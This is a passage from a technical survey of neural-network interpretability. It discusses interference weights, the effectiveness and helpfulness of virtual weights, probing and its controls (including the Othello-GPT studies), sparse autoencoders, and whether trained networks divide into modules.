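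Interference affects weights as well as activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly consider a network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then recovers them. Ideally, the 100 × 100 table of virtual weights would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But that table would have rank 100, and a table that passes through 20 dimensions has rank at most 20, so some of the 9,900 other entries can't be zero. These *interference weights* are a side effect of the compression and don't help with the task.

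Overlap between features can also create large virtual weights that the network doesn't need. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that every overlapping feature contributes to a virtual weight in proportion to the overlap. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the largest overlap with a given direction is usually about 0.23. If the network needs a virtual weight of 10 from one feature to an output, a second feature that overlaps with it by 0.23 gets a virtual weight of about 2.3 to the same output, which can exceed the second feature's useful weights. If the second feature is never active when that output is plausible, the error hardly affects the training loss, so training does little to correct it.

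Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones would not separate them. They describe these results as very preliminary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later used a learned filter to rank the weights in such a toy model, and removing the lowest-ranked ones gave a lower loss than the full model's. A toy model has a known task with a known solution, but researchers have to decide which weights in a language model are useful without that information.

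### Expanding a tiny language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to do this for a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's error so that the outputs stayed exactly the same. They then multiplied out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions make 5,120 possible inputs, which gives about 331 million virtual weights.

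| Virtual weights | Size of table | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through the heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through the heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

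The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". It succeeds because the direct, attention and MLP paths all give "E" a fairly high score, although none ranks it first. Their highest-scoring tokens are "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", respectively. The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a weight. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They estimate this as

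effectiveness = ½ · average of Varₚ(a)

where a lists the weight's contributions to the logits, p is the model's probability for each token, and the average is over a large amount of text. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, this becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation of the weight's source. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if it leads to a token that the model already considers almost impossible. Suppose a source is active, with s = 1, on 1% of tokens. A weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.000001 has an effectiveness of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40,000 times as much.

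The *helpfulness* of a weight is the average increase in the model's loss when someone removes it. For a weight that leads directly to the logit of token j, removal changes the loss on one token by

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)

Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the last term is always zero. The weight is positive, so the logarithm is negative, and removing the weight always lowers the loss. The weight is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", among other plausible endings in capitals.

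Sometimes the largest weights are very helpful, as in a feature that responds to Chinese text, where they lead to pieces of Chinese characters. But in a feature for the ends of French and other European words, some of the largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some harmful weights remain mixed with the helpful ones.

Effectiveness also helped explain a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but weights through the attention heads almost cancel them, so they are not good evidence that the feature detects position. The most effective direct weights are negative and come from other kinds of white space. They stop the feature from responding to an ordinary space, while attention to nearby code provides the positive input.

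The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In every group of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss on new text by only 0.01 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. With only 1% left, about as many weights as there were original parameters, performance was much worse.

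The remainder was still far too large to read. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights, since measuring all of them would have taken too much computation even for this model. About 47.6% had a positive average, which corresponds to around 158 million weights in the full model. Some of those averages may be positive by chance, but the clearly helpful weights still number in the tens of millions. Under a looser standard, keeping just enough of the most helpful weights to account for 90% of the total helpfulness takes only 2.43% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Reaching 99% takes 13.6% of the weights. These estimates treat each weight separately, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

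Both measures also depend on ordinary text, so using them gives up part of the appeal of reading weights directly. A weight that does nothing on typical text might matter on the unusual inputs that safety researchers often care about. Interference weights might also help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying alignment, but they aren't fully convinced.

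It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger language model, researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together over millions of tokens. They suspected that these weights were due to interference but had no further evidence.

### Is the network already the short version?

These results bear on the objection that training already packs about as much knowledge of a complicated world as possible into a limited number of parameters. If so, an understandable account of the network would have to be longer than the network itself.

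The expansion from 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights supports part of this. Making each number meaningful required about a hundred times as many numbers, and filtering out the useless ones did not bring the total back down without seriously reducing accuracy. So even in a one-layer model, any description of the weights in terms of tokens and features may be much longer than the weights themselves.

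The network is an imperfect summary of the world, though. The link from "IN" to "utions" reflects no fact about language, and many other virtual weights have almost no effect. Removing one of them from the original network would alter many others, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that thousands of others share.

A longer description can also be easier to use. Someone who wants to know how "IN" directly affects the next token has 4,096 virtual weights to consider, and the few most effective ones already show a sensible pattern. The raw matrices contain fewer numbers but don't show this pattern. The objection is more serious for someone who wants to check everything a network might do.

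Counting helpful weights may also exaggerate the length of the best description. Suppose 500 tokens that end words all raise the scores of the same 1,000 tokens that begin words, by the same amount. That takes 500,000 virtual weights, but one rule and two lists totaling 1,500 tokens would describe it completely. The virtual weights come from only 2.9 million parameters, so they must contain a lot of repetition, but that repetition may not take the form of rules a person could understand.

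Turner and colleagues suspect the problem is their choice of tokens and transcoder features as the basic units. A computation can be dense in one set of directions and sparse in another, as the eight-weight network showed. Some of their transcoder features also respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves to find better units, though Turner and colleagues expect those pieces to interfere with each other too. They suggest recognising a better set of units by the effectiveness and helpfulness of the virtual weights between them. Nearly all of those weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few that remained would be enough to run the model.

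## What does probing reveal, and what does it leave out?

Even a tiny language model can expand into hundreds of millions of virtual weights, but someone with a narrow question may not need to look at any of them. To find out whether a network distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, researchers can run it on a lot of text, record its activations, and train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict each word's part of speech from those activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) points out that probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability, which later adopted it.

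### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. We take sentences in which linguists have tagged every word with its part of speech, run them through the model, and save the activation vector h that one layer produces for each word. We train a classifier on most of the sentences to predict each word's tag from h, without changing the model. Then we measure the classifier's accuracy on the remaining sentences.

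A linear probe has a direction aₖ and a constant bₖ for each tag k, and calculates

P(k | h) = exp(aₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ · h + bⱼ)

If there are only two possible labels, a single direction w is enough:

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

For a numerical property such as latitude, the probe is a linear regression, w · h + b. Researchers usually score it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

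Probing can only find properties that someone has thought to label. Sharkey and colleagues add that defining a property precisely enough to build a good dataset can take a lot of human effort. Even when a probe scores well, we still have to work out why.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A flexible probe with enough data can learn almost any task, as long as the activations identify the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's success might come from this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are unrelated to language, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's *selectivity* is the difference between its accuracy on the linguistic task and its accuracy on the random tags.

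They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to tell apart.

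*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random-tag control doesn't resemble real tagging. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it only one random tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags must be due to the probe alone.

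*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reasonably treats a probe's high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the probed property. However, a network can encode a property without using it.

### Present but unused

Suppose a hidden layer holds h = (x₁, x₂), and the network's output is

y = 3x₁ + 0·x₂

A linear probe with w = (0, 1) recovers x₂ perfectly on both old and new inputs. Yet the output weights show that x₂ has no effect on y. If h = (2, 5), the output is 6, and would still be 6 if x₂ were 500. Transformers probably carry some unused information like this, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there until a later component cancels it.

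To find out whether a network uses a property, we can ablate the direction a probe has found. If w has length 1, that means calculating

h′ = h − (w · h)w

In the example, removing (0, 1) leaves the output at 6, and removing (1, 0) makes it 0.

Real properties often occupy many directions, so in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly from these activations, an easy task because the words were visible in the input.

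| Property removed | Accuracy of the original probe | BERT's word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last column is essential because removing hundreds of directions damages BERT whatever they represent. Removing part of speech hurt BERT much more than removing random directions did. But a probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, and removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much BERT depended on the property.

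"Unused" means unused from that layer onwards and for that task. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. When BERT predicted words hidden from it, removing the boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so the property may still be encoded nonlinearly.

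Removal can also mislead in the opposite way. Suppose the network in the example is a house-price model, x₁ is floor area, and we train a probe to predict the number of bedrooms. The network never calculates that number, but larger houses have more bedrooms, so the probe will do fairly well by reading x₁. Removing the probe's direction destroys the output, and we might wrongly conclude that the network counts bedrooms. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back after the removal and retrained its final step. Word accuracy returned to 92.7% for detailed part of speech. For grammatical relations between words, where the procedure had removed up to 738 of BERT's 768 directions, it returned only to 73.8%, so the removal had probably taken unrelated information as well.

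Another test is to *steer* the network by adding a multiple of the probe's direction,

h′ = h + αw

and checking whether the output changes as it would if the property had changed. Adding 1 to x₁ in the example raises y by 3, while adding any amount to x₂ does nothing. Steering is a stronger test than removal when the property has many possible values, because we can predict exactly how the output should change. The house-price model would still fool it, though, since pushing the "bedrooms" direction would raise the price. And a large push can produce activations that no real input would, so a response to it may not reflect normal behaviour.

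### A board inside a game model

Probes are most useful when they find something that would take far longer to find in the weights. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. The training data contained 20 million games of random legal moves, but no rules or images of the board. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers then retrained it without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model could not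 simply have memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, but the best nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7%. A nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself from the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns. Li and colleagues had some evidence against this, because the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when they applied it to a network with random weights.

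They also edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that the representation was linear under different labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

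To see why the labels matter, let s be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc's colour is then

colour = s × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Even if the network represents s and t perfectly along two directions, no flat boundary can separate the two combinations that give black from the two that give white. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher has asked for the wrong property, even if the network holds the right one in a simple form.

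Steering became simpler too. Adding the probe's direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc and reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Finding these directions from the weights alone would have been much harder. With 8 heads in each of 8 layers, there are 9⁸, or about 43 million, paths through the attention heads, even ignoring the MLPs. The linear probes needed only about 100,000 training examples. Once Nanda and colleagues had the directions, they used them to interpret some of the weights. They multiplied each move's starting vector by the value and output matrices of the first-layer heads and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The first attention layer therefore marks a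 square as no longer empty by copying the move that filled it.

The board state that the probe reads doesn't fully explain how the network chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right legal moves at a layer before the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are often enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use more than one method.

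### What later Othello studies found

*MetaOthello* (2026) also found the linear board in transformers trained on several variants of the game, although probes were less accurate in early layers and in networks that had learned more than one variant. Researchers have also used the board to interpret individual neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite Singh and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons for the disc-trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

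It is less certain that the network has a consistent model of the game, especially if it learned from games played by people. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games. Their best nonlinear probe recovered about 91% of the board's squares, and about 95% of the network's top predictions were legal moves. But Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which a championship-trained network predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The version trained on random games treated identical boards much more consistently.

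*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether Othello networks would use their representation of the board to learn new tasks, by fine-tuning each network on small datasets with randomly generated outputs and checking whether it gave the same answer for move sequences that led to the same board. The networks had learned to play legally nearly 100% of the time, but they did not rely on the board when learning the new tasks. A probe and a steering test can therefore show that a network uses a representation for one task without showing that it will use that representation for another.

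### Probes on language models

Language brings a further problem, because the input text often gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, went back to published probes and asked how well a simple model could predict the same properties from the text alone, without any activations. He calls this score the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input, and a probe's result is easier to interpret as a share of the gap between them:

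share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the Othello studies, a rule that records who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80% of the colours right. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network tracked flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%.

An earlier study reported that Llama-2, a family of language models released in 2023, represents the coordinates of places around the world. Garg found that short letter sequences in the places' names alone predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.61, presumably because names reflect local languages, though the probes still did much better. For places within New York City, however, letter sequences scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest, so the probes' scores are not evidence that the models represent locations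 within the city.

Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class were 94% to 98% accurate on Llama-2's chat version. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so they were a poor test of whether the model infers the attributes.

Changing the inputs is a good way to expose such shortcuts. In two datasets of true and false statements about which number is larger, a text-only classifier got 97% to 99% right from the wording. When Garg tested the same classifier on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Probes trained on the number statements reached 97% on the translations. A direction that separates true from false on such different subjects is probably related to truth, although accuracy alone doesn't show that the model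 uses it.

Garg could not calculate exact ceilings for the language models and assumed perfect scores were possible. A better text-only classifier might also raise some of the floors. But even with inexact ceilings and floors, his comparisons show that high accuracy alone can mean very little.

Researchers have also adapted random-label controls to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would be useful when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning were useful more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a useful activation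 above a useless one, for which guessing gives 0.5. All 50 main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

A probe can also score worse on changed inputs even though the network represents the property as well as before. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, which required them to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. When he changed the data so that random error mattered more, the R² of a probe for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Most of the drop occurred because the new data contained less information about the property.

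The transformer's own predictions did get worse. Its error had been within 3% of that of an ideal statistician who knew the true variation, but it rose to more than twice the statistician's error. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since the transformer had to infer the variation from less informative data. Still, it is a reason not to use a probe's score to judge how well a network will perform on unfamiliar inputs.

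### Finding directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder avoids the need to choose a property in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector h from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b)

ĥ = W_d z

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_d is a direction that may correspond to a feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the inputs that activate it.

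An autoencoder can reveal features that nobody thought to label, but it describes only activations. In the example with h = (x₁, x₂), a good autoencoder would find both quantities, because rebuilding h requires both. Its result would not show that the output does not depend on x₂. To find that out, someone would have to check the output weights or remove the x₂ feature.

The reconstruction can also lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text often had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did. An autoencoder also often has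 more parameters than the layer it describes, so applying one to every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing power.

Othello-GPT is again a useful test because researchers know what they are looking for. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues in which autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features, although linear probes could read the whole board. Cao and colleagues' own autoencoders did recover the board, and also made illegal moves easier to detect from sudden changes in activations between moves. The probability of ranking an illegal move above a legal one rose from about 0.68 to 0.75 with the best of eight types of autoencoder.

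### What neurons contribute

A way to bring use back into the analysis is to measure how much each neuron affects the output, and then look for patterns in those effects. A simple measure of neuron j's contribution is its activation times the output's sensitivity to it:

cⱼ = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

In the small example, the contributions are 3x₁ and 0. They add up to y, and the unused quantity has disappeared.

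Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method called CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. In a nonlinear network the sensitivity changes with the activations, so they averaged it over ten steps between a reference point and the actual values. They ran 50,000 images through ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured how much each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image) contributed to the score of the class the network chose. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations. Each direction it found, which they call a *mode*, is a set of channels that tend to affect the output together.

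In every layer, more channels had large activations than made large contributions, which means many active channels contributed little to the answer. The modes also matched particular image classes better than activation patterns did, especially in the middle layers. When Melander and colleagues removed the 2% of channels that mattered most in two modes for black widow spiders, the network became much worse at recognising those spiders, but its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, the modes identified the channels a class depended on more reliably than activation patterns did.

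This is a substantial improvement on describing activations alone, and training the autoencoder took only a few minutes per layer. But the contributions depend on the images and the chosen output, so a channel that contributes nothing in this dataset may matter elsewhere. They also don't explain how earlier layers produced the channel's activation. The method worked less well when Melander and colleagues used it to remove classes from a vision transformer, and they have not yet used it to interpret a language model.

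### Comparing the two approaches

The two approaches are most useful together. A probe can suggest which directions are worth tracing through the weights, as it did for empty squares in Othello, and the weights or an intervention can show whether the network uses those directions.

| | Reading the architecture and weights | Probing activations |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The weights, and directions with known meanings to trace between | Recorded activations, and labelled examples of a property chosen in advance |
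| What it shows | How strongly one part can directly affect another, on any input | Whether a simple model can extract the property at a particular layer, on inputs like the ones tested |
| Typical error | Treating a large weight as important when it is due to interference or rarely has any effect | Treating a property as used when it is only present, or crediting the network with what the probe or the input text supplied |
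| Cost | Little computation for each weight, but the number of weights and paths soon becomes too large for people to examine | Little computation for each probe, but every new property needs labels, and showing that the network uses it needs further experiments |

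## Do ordinarily trained networks divide into modules?

A probe finds one property at a time, but people could study a network piece by piece if it divided into modules. Researchers have looked for modules in ordinarily trained networks among neurons, individual weights and subspaces of activations, and the answer depends on which of these count as the pieces. The work on neurons and weights dates from 2020 to 2022 and mostly used small networks, so it is now more useful as history than as evidence about current language models.

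### Clusters of neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons using only the weights. They took the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the link between two neurons. For a group of neurons X, let W(X) be the total strength of the links that leave X, and let vol(X) be the sum of its neurons' link strengths, which counts links inside the group twice. The *normalised cut*, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

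n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Each term is the share of a group's link strength that leads out of the group, so n-cut/k is the average share. This average is 0 if the groups are completely separate. With 12 groups of equal size, it would be about 11/12 (92%) if link strength were unrelated to the groups. For the two equal groups that illustrated Q earlier, with a tenth of the possible links between them, the n-cut is 0.18.

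Finding the division with the lowest n-cut would take far too long in a large network. *Spectral clustering* finds a good one in three steps:

1. Put the link strengths in a table A and each neuron's total link strength on the diagonal of a table D, then calculate L = I − D⁻¹A.
2. Take the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each has one entry per neuron, so together they give every neuron k coordinates.
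3. Group neurons whose coordinates are close together.

If the network consisted of k disconnected pieces, these eigenvectors would be constant within each piece, so all the neurons in a piece would map to the same point. Weak links between the pieces would move the neurons only slightly away from that point.

A low n-cut is weak evidence of modules by itself, because a few large weights among many small ones will produce some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with untrained networks and with 50 copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer.

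The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Some also went through *pruning*, which here meant gradually deleting 90% of the weights in a final phase of training. Some used *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. When divided into 12 groups, untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so on average about 86% of a group's link strength led out of it.

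| Trained network | n-cut | Average share leaving a group | n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.02 | 84% | 10.17 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 83% | 10.30 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 74% | 9.18 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 70% | 9.25 |
| Pruning and L1 regularisation | 10.06 | 84% | 2.72 |

In the first four rows, every network was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. It was surprising that networks trained with dropout were clusterable, since one might expect dropout to make neurons rely on many others instead of a few. Networks trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights, were far less clusterable than random arrangements of the same weights.

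These clusters are weak. Even with pruning and dropout, 70% of a typical group's link strength led to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this work replaced, calls its trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

Other architectures gave mixed results. Small pruned convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns in every part of an image, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A larger one, trained on small colour photographs, was reliably more clusterable only with both pruning and dropout. Six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the margin could be tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, compared with an average of 4.19 after shuffling, a difference of only half a percentage point in the share of link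 strength leaving a group. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help anyone interpret the network.

Clusters seem to appear when a network fits its data, even if the data have no structure. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, they were no more clusterable than untrained networks, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 random images, networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and each became more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, slightly lower than that of networks trained on real digits. Clusters are therefore not good evidence that a network has found separate parts in its task.

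Training on tasks with separate parts sometimes made networks more clusterable. When each image contained two digits side by side and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, pruned networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap was much smaller (8.92 and 9.04). But training on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, recognising digits and counting vertical lines, did not produce especially clusterable networks. Their n-cuts fell between those of networks trained on each task alone.

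### Do the clusters have functions?

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tested whether clusters mattered to a network that recognised items of clothing. Each test removed only the part of a cluster that lay in one layer, because removing a whole cluster would do serious damage whatever its function. Some of these parts were clearly important. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than removing any of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. Many other parts were very small or made little difference. The paper says it provides "almost no understanding" of what the modules do.

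*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) measured importance and coherence in a wider range of image classifiers. A group of neurons is important if removing it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons tend to respond to the same features of the input. The paper compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important on average. They were reliably more coherent than the random groups, except when the feature was the class of the image.

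Neither measure amounts to a double dissociation. A search for clusters can also miss modules completely, as it would in the rotated two-function network.

### Sets of weights

Two functions can share neurons and still use different weights, because a neuron may simply pass on signals from several sources. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber therefore looked for modules among individual weights. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights and chose a subtask. Then they trained a *mask*, which either keeps or deletes each weight. The mask has one adjustable number lᵢ for each weight and keeps that weight with probability sigmoid(lᵢ), which starts at 0.9. Training minimises

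error on the subtask + α(l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + …)

where a larger α favours deleting more weights. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above ½. It can't rescale the weights it keeps, which would let it change the network's function instead of isolating part of it.

The researchers tested whether different functions use different weights, and whether a network uses the same weights each time it needs the same function. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra input to specify the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the middle layers, which suggests some specialisation. With only the addition weights left, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent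 network tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations seem to have been less separate.

To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to calculate both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A network could have used the same weights for both sums, at least when it received one pair at a time. But the masks for the two sums had few weights in common. When the researchers deleted every weight that the mask for a + b had kept, a feedforward network's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% on a + b but was still 94% on c + d. Deleting the weights for c + d instead left accuracy at 92% on a + b and 21% on c + d.

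This is a double dissociation, but between two learned copies of the same function, addition. A network can therefore pass the usual test for modularity and still need a longer description than necessary, because a reader who has understood one adder still has to find and check the other.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that reuse is hard to learn because a network has no separate mechanism for routing information. To use one adder for both sums, the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same form, but the weights that move information also transform it. In their experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether the functions were alike.

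They also found signs that networks do not compose general rules. In one experiment, they trained a network to translate all kinds of commands, such as "jump twice", into sequences of moves. They then trained a mask on a set that included "jump" alone and other verbs in combinations, but not "jump" in combinations. This set contained enough information to work out the rules. If the network had used one general rule for "twice", the mask would have kept it, and "jump twice" would still have worked. Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, for both a recurrent network and a transformer. In the recurrent network's output layer, the mask had deleted almost half of the weights for the "jump" move, so the network seems to have had weights for particular combinations.

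Image classifiers also had weights for particular classes. When the researchers trained a mask on every class except one, the network became much worse at recognising the missing class and only slightly worse at the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, it tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds.

Because a mask is trained on the subtask, it might select weights that can do the subtask together but that the original network did not use together. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* cites work by Ramanujan and colleagues, which found that even networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well. Showing that the kept weights can do a task is therefore weak evidence that the original network used them together. Deleting those weights and testing the remaining network gives stronger evidence, because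 it shows what the network loses without them.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

Even if we agree to group neurons, we can group them by what they respond to (*upstream* similarity) or by what they affect (*downstream* similarity). Suppose a network has four hidden neurons, with

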